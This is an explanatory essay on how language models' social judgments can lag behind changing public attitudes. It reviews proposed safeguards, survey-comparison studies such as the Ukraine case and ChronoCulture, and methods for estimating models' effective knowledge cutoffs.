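# Cutoff dates, domain restrictions and retraining as safeguards against outdated social judgments in language models

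## The problem and the three proposed safeguards

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what comes next. Its predictions are based on writing that its developer collected up to some date. People ask these models whether a joke is offensive, whether a landlord behaved fairly, or how long a reasonable shop takes to mop up a spill. Each answer is a social judgment, a statement about what is acceptable, reasonable, fair or offensive, or about what people consider to be so. Attitudes on these matters change, but the collected writing stays the same. A social judgment is stale when it fitted the attitudes of an earlier time but does not fit those of the time that matters.

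In 2025 the legal scholar Yonathan Arbel proposed three safeguards against outdated judgments by language models: state the date at which the model's training text ends, keep the model out of areas where attitudes change quickly, and retrain it to reflect current norms. The concern predates ChatGPT and stems from how developers build these models.

### Training and the knowledge cutoff

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the program receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, a word or piece of one. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to make the correct token slightly more probable next time. This happens trillions of times. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of its Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 200 for every parameter.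 A model of that size cannot store all its training text word for word, so training compresses the text into general patterns, including regularities in how people praise, blame and excuse one another. Developers do not enter these attitudes as a list, and nobody can look one up afterwards to check its date.

The second stage is post-training, which shapes how the model answers. Developers train it further on examples of good replies. They also have raters compare pairs of replies, then adjust the model's parameters to favour the kind the raters prefer. According to *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online news story on the international scientific review of that name, improvements in ability increasingly come from this stage. Post-training matters for social judgments because it adds the attitudes of the raters and of the company that instructs them. A model can therefore combine pretraining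 text from many decades with preferences that a developer gathered in a single year.

After training, the developer releases the model with its parameters fixed. The developer also states a knowledge cutoff, the date after which the training data contains no text. OpenAI gives September 2024 as the cutoff for GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. The newest text in its training data was almost a year old at release, and the gap grows for as long as people use the model.

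Many products partly work around this limit with retrieval, in which software searches the web or a database and gives the model the results along with the question. The model can then quote a poll from last week, but its parameters do not change, and they still determine how it interprets the poll and which view it offers when nobody has asked for a poll. The search may also return old or one-sided pages, and users often cannot tell whether an answer came from a live search or from training. Retrieval works best on questions of fact, such as who won an election. It works less well when someone asks whether a remark was out of line, because there may be no page that contains that judgment.

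### Value lock-in

The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru described an early version of this worry in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They argue that social movements deliberately use words to unsettle the dominant account of events, which produces new norms and new ways of speaking. A technology that relies on older text therefore risks what they call "value-lock", in which it keeps reproducing older and less inclusive understandings.

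Their main example is Wikipedia during the growth of Black Lives Matter, the movement against police violence towards Black Americans. As the movement grew, editors covered more shootings of Black people and wrote the articles sooner after the event. They also created or revised articles about earlier shootings and connected them with the new ones. A model with an earlier cutoff would therefore lack the recent events and also contain the old account of earlier ones.

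Newer text does not automatically fix this. Bender and Gebru point out that news media ignore some protest movements and favour dramatic or violent moments when covering others. A model has little to learn from if a movement is poorly documented, whatever the cutoff date. The two also doubt that even large corporations can afford to retrain their biggest models often enough to keep up with social change. They see fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller, selected set of text, as a possible substitute. But someone would have to find text that reflects the new views and a way to test whether the model had learned them.

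#MeToo, the movement against sexual harassment that spread worldwide in 2017, changed what many people regard as sexually inappropriate behaviour, and men and women still assess such behaviour differently. A developer who writes a definition of sexually inappropriate behaviour into a product, or chooses to leave an older one in place, agrees with some people and disagrees with others.

Later the same year, a group led by researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, included the idea in a list of 21 risks. Their paper, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), defines value lock-in as fixing temporary values in a technology that cannot update as society develops. They call the result "frozen moments", a phrase from the theorist Donna Haraway. They recommend continually updating models with broader and newer data, except for models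 intended to represent a particular community at a particular time.

In support they cite experiments by Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues, who found that language models did worse on text from outside the period of their training data. Making the models larger did not remove the deficit, but adding newer training text reduced it. This is evidence that models become outdated. However, the experiments measured word prediction, and a model can fall behind on names and events while it still represents public attitudes accurately, or the reverse.

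Weidinger and colleagues describe a second harm, that locked-in values may slow social change. English speakers once referred to an unknown doctor or lawyer as "he" by default, and many now write "they". If a widely used model keeps producing the older form, people may adopt it and publish text that the next model is trained on. Nobody had observed this loop when Weidinger and colleagues described it. If it does occur, comparing models with opinion surveys misses part of the harm, because the public's views will also have changed less than they otherwise would.

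Both papers argue from how language and movements work, without comparing a model's social judgments with survey responses from before and after a change. They don't establish how large the lag is or which subjects it affects.

### Models in place of survey respondents

Courts often decide a case by asking what a reasonable person would have done or understood, but they seldom have data on what ordinary people think. Arbel's running example in *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) is a lawsuit over a Pepsi commercial that appeared to offer a Harrier fighter jet in exchange for Pepsi points. In 1999 Judge Kimba Wood ruled that no reasonable person could have taken the offer seriously. The commercial was aimed at teenagers, and the judge had only intuition about how they would interpret it. Arbel suggests that a judge in that position could ask a language model, much as judges consult dictionaries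 about the meaning of a word, and remain free to rule otherwise. He thinks this would be most directly useful where the law simply asks what people think, and less so where it asks what they ought to do.

Arbel uses language models as simulated respondents, prompting them to answer as members of the public would. Each respondent is a separate session with no memory of the others. He ran each study both with and without personas. With a persona, the session plays a described person, such as a 61-year-old Hispanic woman who leans Democrat, owns her home and finished her education at high school. Without one, the model answers in its usual voice as an assistant. In two of his three studies, Arbel randomly assigned the respondents to different versions of a story and compared the answers between versions. This guards against answers merely memorised from law books, because a session might reproduce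 the textbook answer but has no access to what another session replied to a slightly different story. Across the three studies, he collected nearly 10,000 simulated judgments from up to eight models, including GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1.

The first study repeats Christopher Jaeger's experiment on negligence. People read about accidents in which someone had failed to take a precaution and rated how negligent that person was. Jaeger varied whether 90% or 10% of people take the precaution and whether it was worth its cost. The answers of both Jaeger's participants and the models depended far more on how common the precaution was than on its cost, which legal textbooks tend to stress.

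Arbel's second study used an experiment on consent by Roseanna Sommers. A customer buys a product only to earn reward points and plans to give the product away. In one version, the clerk lies about the product, calling a camera a bicycle. In the other, the clerk describes the product truthfully but lies about the points. Participants said the lie about the points mattered more to the customer, but they also said the customer had consented more fully in that case. Seven of the eight models also judged consent to be fuller when the clerk lied about the points.

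The table sets the shifts among people beside the shifts among simulated respondents with personas.

| What changed in the story | What respondents rated | Shift among people | Shift among models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precaution common instead of rare | Negligence, 21-point scale | +4.98 | +9.71 |
| Precaution worth its cost instead of too costly | Negligence, 21-point scale | +1.11 (not statistically significant) | +4.41 |
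| Lie about the points instead of the product | How much the lie mattered, 7-point scale | +0.85 | +1.40 |
| Lie about the points instead of the product | How far the customer consented, 7-point scale | +1.04 | +0.35 |

All four shifts go in the same direction in people and in models. But compared with people, the models showed roughly twice the effect of common practice, four times the effect of cost, and only a third of the shift in consent. They also rated consent lower overall, at about 2 points on the scale, while people gave around 4. Arbel suspects that post-training is responsible, since developers train models to be cautious about consent, but his design could not isolate the cause. Removing the personas from the prompt raised the effect of cost on the models' negligence ratings from 4.41 points to 6.75.

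The third study uses a survey by Meirav Furth-Matzkin and Sommers about a consumer who hears that a service has no fee, then finds a charge of $2.99 per payment in the fine print. Ordinary people thought a court would probably enforce the charge, were less sure that the consumer had agreed to it, and found it unfair. All eight models' ratings followed the same order. The survey also included legally trained respondents, so Arbel could compare the models with both groups. Five of the eight models were closer to the ordinary respondents, a split that could easily occur by chance.

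Arbel concludes that simulated respondents can show what tends to matter to people but are much less reliable on how much it matters. This limit is relevant to outdated judgments because when attitudes change, the considerations people weigh usually stay much the same, but more people object to something or they object more strongly. Both are changes in amount, which the models estimated badly.

His replications also could not have revealed a lag, because the human studies had all appeared by 2021 and the models came out years later. A model with attitudes stuck at 2020 would have passed these tests as easily as an up-to-date one, and perhaps more easily.

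Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) made a later comparison using more recent human answers. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, they put 25 questions about reasonable quantities to 26 models and recruited 500 people, about half of whom gave the reasonable amount and the rest the ideal one. The models' typical answers mostly fell within the human range, but their answers varied less than people's did. When asked how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat, the models almost always answered 24. On some questions, the human and model answers differed widely. The median person would let the government detain an immigrant for 10 days before deportation, while the median model answer was 90 days.

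The models' answers also resembled those of people aged 45 and over slightly more than those of younger people. This gap may reflect outdated attitudes, but the make-up of the training text could also explain it, since Patel and colleagues found tilts of similar size towards white and more educated respondents. A single survey cannot show whether a model's views are out of date or were never representative. The researchers plan to repeat the questions over time.

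### Democratic lag and the safeguards against it

In his recommendations for good practice, Arbel observes that what counts as reasonable changes over time, while training data captures social norms at one moment in history. The result, he says, is a "democratic lag" in which models reflect past majorities instead of present ones. He asks whether negligence judgments in 2025 should rest on a model trained before #MeToo or before the pandemic, and compares the difficulty to the dispute over originalism, the doctrine that a constitution keeps the meaning it had when it was adopted.

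The example is hypothetical for the models in Arbel's studies, which all came out in 2025 and have training text that runs well past both events. The practical questions are what has changed since a given model's cutoff and how much older text still influences a model whose cutoff is recent. Arbel also sees some value in old models, because one trained on text from an earlier period could help show what people of that period believed. Human surveys age as well. He notes that when the US Federal Trade Commission reviewed its rules on "made in the USA" labels in 2020, it relied on a survey that was a quarter of a century old.

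He then proposes the three safeguards:

1. A cutoff tag, which he calls "temporal tagging". Metadata states the model's knowledge cutoff, so that users can adjust for cultural shifts since that date.
2. A domain restriction, under the name "domain awareness". Practitioners should avoid using the models in contexts where social attitudes are shifting rapidly.
3. Retraining or fine-tuning. For some applications, developers may need to do this regularly to keep a model in line with contemporary social norms.

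The proposal is a single four-sentence paragraph. Arbel says only that such measures can partly address the lag, and he tests none of them. He does not say how fast a shift must be to count as rapid, how often "regular" is, or who should decide these questions.

Each safeguard also depends on something his experiments do not examine. A cutoff tag helps only if the stated date matches the attitudes in the model's answers and the reader knows which way, and how far, opinion has moved since then. A judge who knew that would need the model less. To apply a domain restriction, someone has to recognise that opinion on a subject is changing quickly while the change is still under way, without relying on the model to point it out. Retraining works only if newer text and newer preferences replace the older attitudes, and Bender and Gebru warned in 2021 that developers would need a way to check this.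 The evidence on these empirical questions comes mostly from research with other aims, on how models date their own knowledge, how well they predict opinion polls from different years, and how further training changes their answers.

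## What makes a social judgment stale

In 1996, 70% of people surveyed in Bangladesh thought army rule was a very bad way to govern the country. In 2018, only 39% thought so. If a language model puts the 2018 figure at 70%, its judgment is stale. A judgment is stale if it was once right but later stopped being right.

Whether a social judgment is stale depends on what it is used for. It should usually reflect present attitudes, but a court deciding whether someone behaved reasonably in 2015 may need the attitudes of 2015.

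Users also call a model outdated when it gets a recent fact wrong, uses an old word, describes a society that never existed or gives an opinion they dislike. A newer cutoff or a date label would do little about some of these faults, so it helps to tell them apart.

### Old facts, old words and pictures that never fitted

In *The Gold in Bias*, a catalogue of 30 kinds of bias in AI systems, Maghool and Ceravolo (2026) group several of these faults under the name "temporal bias". They say it occurs when developers train a model on a fixed snapshot of data that does not account for changing trends, knowledge or social norms. Such a model may name former officeholders as current ones, repeat gender stereotypes that have become unacceptable, or miss a legal reform. In their only worked example, a financial chatbot in 2025 runs on a model trained in 2020 and recommends shares in Zoom, Peloton and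 Netflix because those companies grew during the pandemic.

The share tip rests on an outdated fact, and a web search for current prices is enough to show that it is wrong. An attitude is a spread of answers across a population, so measuring its current state takes a survey. A model can also be wrong about a fact but right about the related attitude, or the reverse. It may not know that a country has legalised same-sex marriage and still estimate correctly how many people there support it, or it may know the law and misjudge public support.

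Maghool and Ceravolo trace temporal bias in one passage to data whose patterns no longer match the world, and in another to missing data. Either could make a social judgment stale, but they call for different repairs. A developer can add newer opinions if the training text lacks them, but if decades of older writing outweigh the newer opinions already there, adding a little more new text may have no effect.

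A model's vocabulary is a poor guide to whether its social judgments are current. A model that writes "stewardess" may still estimate accurately how many people today think mothers of small children should have jobs, and one that uses all the newest terms could give the 1990 figure. Post-training might well produce the second kind of model, because a rater notices a dated word at once but would need a survey to notice a dated percentage. The exception is a question about the word itself, such as whether people find it offensive, because that is a social judgment and can go stale like any other.

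Some of a model's judgments about society were wrong from the start. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, a report for the polling organisation Pew Research Center, found that simulated respondents estimated the American public mood poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The simulated respondents also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal, according to another chapter of the report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026). Some of those exaggerated gaps may match an earlier year in which the groups really were that far apart, but nobody has shown this, and a simpler explanation is that the model stereotypes the groups.

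Maghool and Ceravolo put errors of this kind in a separate category, "data coverage bias". Their example is a medical model that works badly for rural patients because its developers used records from urban hospitals. The rural patients have not changed since the hospitals collected the records, so newer records from the same hospitals would not help.

They distinguish both categories from "historical bias", in which a system reproduces past discrimination. For example, a hiring program may favour men because its training records come from a male-dominated industry. Historical bias is judged by the standard of fairness. A model that reports a prejudice most people still share is describing current attitudes accurately, however unfair they are.

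### Reports and verdicts

A user can ask a language model how many people think it is rude to phone someone without texting first, or whether doing so is rude. The first answer is a report of what people think, which a survey can show to be wrong. The second is the model's own verdict, and a survey can show only how many people agree with it.

A language model's social judgment is stale only if it fits what people generally thought at some earlier time and no longer fits what they think now. A user who dislikes a judgment may call it outdated even though a large minority holds that view today, or few people have ever held it. The judgment may also come from instructions that a company gave its raters last year and have little to do with old text. Whether a stale judgment is bad depends on whether judgments ought to follow the majority, which no survey can settle.

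With simulated respondents, the distinction between a verdict and a report is less clear, because the researcher adds up the verdicts and treats the total as a report on the population. If the total is wrong, the cause may be how the model simulates individuals, and the same model might have given a better figure if asked for one directly.

### Measuring a change in attitudes

To say how stale a report is, one needs a number for how far opinion has moved. The usual choice for answers that have an order, such as "very good" to "very bad", is the normalized Wasserstein distance. It measures how far one response distribution, the share of people on each answer, must shift along the scale to become the other. The calculation uses cumulative shares, meaning the share of people who chose a given answer or any answer before it. For a question with $K$ possible answers and two distributions $p$ and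 $q$ with cumulative shares $F_p$ and $F_q$, the distance is

$$W(p,q) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=1}^{K-1} \left|F_p(j) - F_q(j)\right|$$

The measure is the sum of the absolute gaps between the cumulative shares, divided by the number of answer options minus one. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when everyone has moved from one end of the scale to the other.

The Bangladesh figures come from *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that compares models with old and new surveys from 72 countries.

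| Is army rule good or bad? | 1996 | 2018 | Cumulative, 1996 | Cumulative, 2018 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 1.0% | 13.1% | 1.0% | 13.1% | 12.1 |
| Fairly good | 5.8% | 25.9% | 6.8% | 39.0% | 32.2 |
| Fairly bad | 23.1% | 22.2% | 29.9% | 61.2% | 31.3 |
| Very bad | 70.1% | 38.9% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The gaps add up to 75.6 percentage points, or 0.756, and dividing by three gives about 0.25. Because every gap here runs in the same direction, this means the average answer moved about a quarter of the way along the scale, towards approval of army rule.

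"Very bad" was the most common answer in both years. A test that checks only whether a model picks the most common answer would therefore not detect a model whose answers still matched 1996 opinion. Across the benchmark, the most common answer stayed the same in 68% of the cases where opinion had shifted. That answer can also change when opinion has barely moved. When Americans rated the conflict between unemployed people and people with jobs, the most common answer changed from "not very strong" in 1987 to "strong" in 1992, but the distance between the two surveys is only 0.024.

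A distance of 0.25 is unusual. Saha and colleagues count anything up to 0.03 as stable and anything from 0.20 as a very strong shift, and only 390 of their 10,360 comparisons reach 0.20. In nearly four-fifths of all the comparisons, opinion moved by less than 0.10, although the surveys were often a decade or more apart.

### Tracing an error to its source

The same measure gives the error of a model's report: the distance between the distribution it predicts and the one that a survey finds. Call the prediction $P$ and the survey results $G_{\text{then}}$ and $G_{\text{now}}$. The three distances obey the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour:

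$$W(P, G_{\text{now}}) \le W(P, G_{\text{then}}) + W(G_{\text{then}}, G_{\text{now}})$$

A model's error today is at most its error about the past plus the change since then. This limit holds because it holds for each cumulative share separately. If a model is 5 points from the old share and the old share is 10 points from the new one, the model is at most 15 points from the new one.

Staleness can explain no more of a model's error than the amount opinion has moved, so it can be the main problem only where opinion has moved a long way. If opinion on a question has moved by 0.05 and a model is off by 0.20 today, it was off by at least 0.15 about the past as well, and most of its error has nothing to do with time. Most attitudes in the benchmark moved by less than 0.10, so large errors on those questions must have another source.

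The sum is an upper limit, and the actual error may be much smaller. Three invented predictions for Bangladesh illustrate this.

| Prediction | Error for 1996 | Error for 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| The exact 1996 shares | 0 | 0.25 |
| Everyone answers "very bad" | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| A quarter of people on each answer | 0.37 | 0.12 |

The model with the exact 1996 shares is purely stale. The model that has everyone answer "very bad" reaches the upper limit. A third of its present error comes from exaggerating how much people agreed in 1996, and the rest from the change since then. The model that splits answers evenly reflects no knowledge of Bangladesh, yet it comes closest to the 2018 survey because opinion happened to spread out after 1996. A good score against a recent survey is therefore weak evidence that a model is up to date.

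Diagnosing staleness requires results for the same question from at least two survey years, and the model's prediction should be close to the older result and clearly further from the newer one. Saha and colleagues apply part of this test before they examine change. They ask the model for a prediction without naming a year and set aside questions where the prediction doesn't fit any survey year well. This removes many cases in which the model was never accurate.

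### GPT-3.5 and the invasion of Ukraine

Sanders, Ulinich and Schneier (2023) ran an early test of simulated opinion against a survey taken after a model's knowledge cutoff. In *Demonstrations of the Potential of AI-based Political Issue Polling*, they compared responses from GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, with the Cooperative Election Study, an annual online survey of about 60,000 Americans. The model's training text ended in September 2021, and the survey took place in the autumn of 2022.

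Sanders and colleagues chose seven issues on which age, gender or race made a difference, since a model could answer many American political questions from ideology alone. They described 80 kinds of person by combining five political ideologies, four age ranges, two genders and two racial categories. For each kind of person and each issue, the model wrote 100 short letters to a newspaper editor in that person's voice, each beginning with a score for the writer's position. The 56,000 answers cost about $18, and the researchers estimate that surveying that many people would have cost at least a thousand times more.

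The table gives the results by ideological group for the six issues other than Ukraine. A correlation of 1 would mean that the simulated averages rise and fall exactly in step with the human ones from group to group. The error is the average percentage by which the simulated score differed from the human one.

| Issue | Correlation | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on all abortions | 0.98 | 6% |
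| Approval of the Supreme Court | 0.97 | about 10% or less |
| Feeling safe around the police | 0.93 | 38% |
| Background checks on gun buyers under 21 | 0.91 | 29% |
| More fossil fuel production | 0.86 | 23% |
| Importing prescription drugs | 0.67 | 31% |

Sanders and colleagues call the match between ideological groups excellent, and it was excellent on abortion and the Supreme Court. But the correlations make the model look more accurate than it is, because they compare only five groups, which mostly line up from very liberal to very conservative, and ignore the overall level of the answers. If every group in the country moved ten points in the same direction, a stale model would keep its perfect correlation. On the police question, the model ordered the groups correctly but still missed by 38%, partly because it overstated how unsafe liberals feel.

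The model did worse on age, race and gender. In the survey, older people felt much safer around the police than younger people did, and younger people were less supportive of producing more fossil fuel. The model reproduced neither pattern. It also predicted a wide gap between men and women over a total ban on abortion, but the gap in the survey was small. Age gaps like these are unlikely to have appeared within a year of the cutoff, so the model probably never had them right. The study cannot confirm this because it used only one survey year.

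The seventh question was whether the United States should stay out of the response to Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The training text covered Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014, the war in the Donbas and the troop build-up of spring 2021, but ended five months before the invasion. Sanders and colleagues added the year to the survey's wording to keep the model from answering about the earlier events.

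The people surveyed supported American involvement almost uniformly, with little difference between liberals and conservatives. The simulated respondents supported it much less and disagreed along ideological lines. The model strongly predicted that very liberal people would oppose involvement.

This prediction had a sensible basis, because in the years the training text covers, the American left had often opposed military intervention, most prominently the invasion of Iraq. The model extended that pattern to a new war. One letter, in the voice of a young liberal man, argued that the country should not police the world and should spend its money on healthcare and education. Such a letter would have been typical in 2003. But the model had no information that in 2022 Russia was the invader, newspapers were reporting possible war crimes, and a Democratic president was calling loudly for support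 for Ukraine.

The Ukraine result is the clearest failure in the study, but it does not quite fit the definition of staleness. Nobody had an opinion about the 2022 invasion in 2021, so the model had no earlier attitude to repeat. Liberals may also have applied their existing views on intervention to a war with a different aggressor, rather than changing those views. In that case the model lacked facts, and a paragraph of news in the prompt might have corrected it. Sanders and colleagues suggest web access and continuous training as remedies, but did not test whether either would have changed the answer.

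The Supreme Court's June 2022 decision to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, also came after the cutoff and before the survey. Yet the model's figures on a total abortion ban and on approval of the Court were its best. The decision probably hardened a division already present in the training text, whereas the invasion brought together people whom the text had placed on opposite sides. If so, whether a model gets opinion on an event wrong depends less on the event's date than on whether the event changes who agrees with whom. This is only a plausible reading, since it rests on two events.

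### Asking newer models for the whole distribution

Two of the same researchers later tested a newer model and asked the questions differently. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) put 84 questions from the same 2022 survey to GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. They divided the population into 20 groups by ideology, gender and race, which gave 1,680 combinations of group and question. For each combination, they had the model answer 20 times as an individual in the group. They also asked it separately what percentage of the group would choose each answer.

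Asking the model for percentages worked better than having it play individuals in 77% of the combinations, and brought the average prediction closer to the survey by about a tenth of the response range. The spread of answers improved most. When the model played individuals, it often gave the same answer all 20 times, as if the whole group agreed. When it stated percentages, the spread was about as wide as in real answers, or slightly wider. A large part of the older method's error therefore came from the role-play, and a researcher who saw only the simulated individuals could easily have mistaken that error for outdated knowledge.

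Gong and colleagues report that the percentages were a mean distance of 0.090 from the survey. They also report that the average answer was off by 0.147 of the response range. They must have scaled the distance differently from the formula above, because under that formula it can never be smaller than the gap between the averages. On the scale used for Bangladesh, the typical error was at least 0.147, which is more than most attitudes in the *ChronoCulture* surveys moved between surveys. The errors were somewhat larger for conservative groups.

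This study does not show whether newer models have overcome the Ukraine problem. GPT-4o-mini's knowledge cutoff is October 2023, a year after the survey and seven months after its publication, so the training text may have included summaries of the results. The 84 questions include some on Ukraine, but Gong and colleagues report no separate error for them.

They did find that they could partly predict the errors. A statistical model that used only the wording of a question and the group it concerned accounted for about 53% of the variation in error on questions it had not been fitted to. They propose relying on the language model where the predicted error is small and surveying people where it is large. This proposal has a gap for outdated attitudes, because all the questions come from a survey that predates the cutoff, so the statistical model was fitted to no examples of errors caused by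 later change.

Verasight, a polling firm with a commercial interest in the answer, published a test with more recent questions. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, found that simulated respondents came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress. On newer or less prominent questions they missed by as much as 12.8 points, and bigger models did not help. Both new and obscure questions are hard for a language model because people have written little about what the public thinks of them. But public opinion on an obscure question may not have changed in twenty years, so an error there doesn't necessarily mean that the model's judgment is out of date.

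## What a training cutoff date measures

The *Models overview* from Anthropic, which develops Claude, lists two cutoff dates for Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models in Arbel's studies. Anthropic trained the model on public information up to July 2025 (the "training data cutoff"), but the model's knowledge is most extensive up to January 2025 (the "reliable knowledge cutoff"). A cutoff tag could carry either date, and they are six months apart.

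The gap probably exists because people keep writing about an event long after it happens. Data collected up to July 2025 includes two years of writing about the summer of 2023 but only a few weeks of writing about June 2025, so training data contains relatively little about the last few months before its cutoff.

### Several dates under one name

Developers sometimes mix the two kinds of date. Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* has a single list of the dates up to which Anthropic trained its models. The date for Claude Haiku 4.5 is July 2025, its training data cutoff. The date for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is August 2025, which Anthropic elsewhere calls the reliable date, with training data up to January 2026. Sonnet's data is therefore six months newer than Haiku's, though the dates in the list are only one month apart.

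Stated dates can also change after release. Anthropic at first described Claude Sonnet 4 as reliable up to March 2025. In later documentation, it moved that date back to January and kept March as the end of the training data.

This confusion carries over into research. *Re-Search* (2026), a study of how language models come up with research ideas, lists the knowledge cutoffs of six models in one table. The entry for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is its training data cutoff. According to the table's notes, the entry for DeepSeek-V4-Flash comes from a statement about only some of the model's data, and the entry for a Qwen model is an outside estimate.

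The date can also differ by subject. According to Google DeepMind's model documentation, *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, the model has a knowledge cutoff of March 2026, but its knowledge may stop at January 2025 in some domains.

Post-training data can have its own cutoff date. NVIDIA (2026) gives its Nemotron 3.5 Lightning model, released in August 2026, a cutoff of September 2025 for pretraining data and May 2026 for post-training data. The post-training date may be more informative for questions about what is offensive, because raters' preferences enter the model at that stage. Anthropic (2026) describes "substantial post-training" for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 but gives no date for that data.

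Even a stated post-training date may not show how current a model's social judgments are. Raters comparing replies in 2026 can be following instructions written in 2023. Anthropic also trains its models partly on text that other models generated. That text is new, but its attitudes may come from the training data of the older model that generated it.

The release date is the easiest date to find. It sets the latest possible date for the training data of a model that people download and run themselves. This limit is less reliable for a model on a company's own servers, because the company can update the model without changing its name.

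### Finding the version of a text that a model predicts best

None of these dates shows how much a model absorbed about a subject. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" for this purpose. A model's effective cutoff for a resource, such as Wikipedia or a country's tax code, is the date of the version that the model matches most closely.

Their test uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_N$,

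$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. If every token gets a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Text that resembles the training data has a lower perplexity than unfamiliar text.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Take about 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia pages, and download each page as it stood in every month from April 2016 to April 2023.
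2. Measure the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version.
3. For each month, discard the highest and lowest 2.5% of the results and average the rest.
4. Take the month with the lowest average as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

The estimated cutoff for three early open models (Pythia, GPT-J and GPT-Neo) was March 2020. This was correct, because all three were trained on a dataset that includes a copy of Wikipedia from that month.

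By contrast, RedPajama, a later open model, was trained on data that includes a full copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but it predicts the versions from mid-2019 best. A user who relied on the date of the newest copy would be off by almost four years.

The training data was public, so Cheng and colleagues could look for the reason by searching it for text resembling the Wikipedia pages and matching each copy to the closest monthly version. More than 80% of the copies in RedPajama's data came from before 2023.

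The first of the two causes they found is that new web crawls contain old pages. Developers get much of their text from Common Crawl, a project that regularly copies large parts of the web. A 2023 crawl picks up whatever is online that year, including copies of Wikipedia pages from as far back as 2016 that other websites never updated. A model trained on a web dataset that excluded Wikipedia's own site was still best at predicting Wikipedia text from around January 2020.

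The second cause is incomplete deduplication. Developers delete repeated text before training, but their software often misses copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. Older versions of a page have had more time to spread across the web in slightly different forms, so many copies of them remain in the training data, while the newest version may appear only once.

Better deduplication does not always help. The dataset behind Pythia deliberately repeats the March 2020 Wikipedia three times. Pythia's developers also trained a version on deduplicated data, and its effective cutoff was earlier because, without the repeats, older copies of Wikipedia from the web had more influence.

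Cheng and colleagues showed that old text can outweigh newer text on the same subject, even when the newer text is in the training data. This matters for outdated judgments, but their evidence covers the wording of encyclopedia pages in models from 2024 and earlier. Outsiders can rarely repeat the full check on commercial models. In *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), an article from Ai2, the research institute that makes the open model Olmo, Marone explains that the team also tested some closed models but could not verify the results without the models' training data.

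### Finding the date at which knowledge of events runs out

A second approach needs only a model's answers. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven for each week. They kept only questions that nobody could reliably answer before the event, such as who was shot dead outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 against the correct one, and its scores agreed closely with those of two human annotators.

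The researchers then put the scores in date order and ran a changepoint method, which looks for dates when the average suddenly shifts. The method cuts the series into stretches and measures how well each stretch's average fits the scores in it. Each extra cut adds a penalty, so the method keeps only large, lasting drops.

The table compares the dates from developers, the dates that the models gave when asked, and the measured drops.

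| Model | Developer's date | Date the model gave | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | August 2023 | 2021 | April and August 2023 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February and September 2023 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024 and January 2025 |
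| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |

The last measured drop is within about three months of the developer's cutoff date for every model here except OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, where it comes ten months before that date.

Claude Sonnet 4's average score was 1.25 up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the two drops may reflect two stages of training. Perhaps Anthropic trained the model broadly on text up to early 2023 and more selectively on later text.

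A reason to doubt this is that eleven models from nine developers have their first drop within the same eight days of February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have changed their data at the same time. The questions may become harder at that point, or the companies may share a source of text that has less material from then on. Testing a model too old to know any of the events would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

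Refusals complicate the measurement further. The prompt instructed models to admit when they did not know an answer, and Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of the questions about events after its last drop. A developer can train a model to decline questions about recent events even when it has some knowledge of them, and the test would then measure where the refusals begin rather than where the knowledge ends.

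### Results for models from 2026

Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems in *FinCutBench*. They wrote 9,000 multiple-choice questions on Chinese and American finance, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, and made the models choose an answer. They also tested four older models, which scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Between the start and end of the test period, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fell by 50 percentage points and that of the older models by only 4, so harder questions explain little of Astra's drop.

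Li and colleagues fitted accuracy with a high level, a slope and a low level instead of a single break. The slope can last for months. OpenAI gives 16 February 2026 as the knowledge cutoff for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's accuracy started to fall after November 2025 and reached its low level in June 2026, so the stated date is partway down the slope. For Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic gives June 2026 as both the reliable date and the end of the training data, but accuracy had been falling since October 2025.

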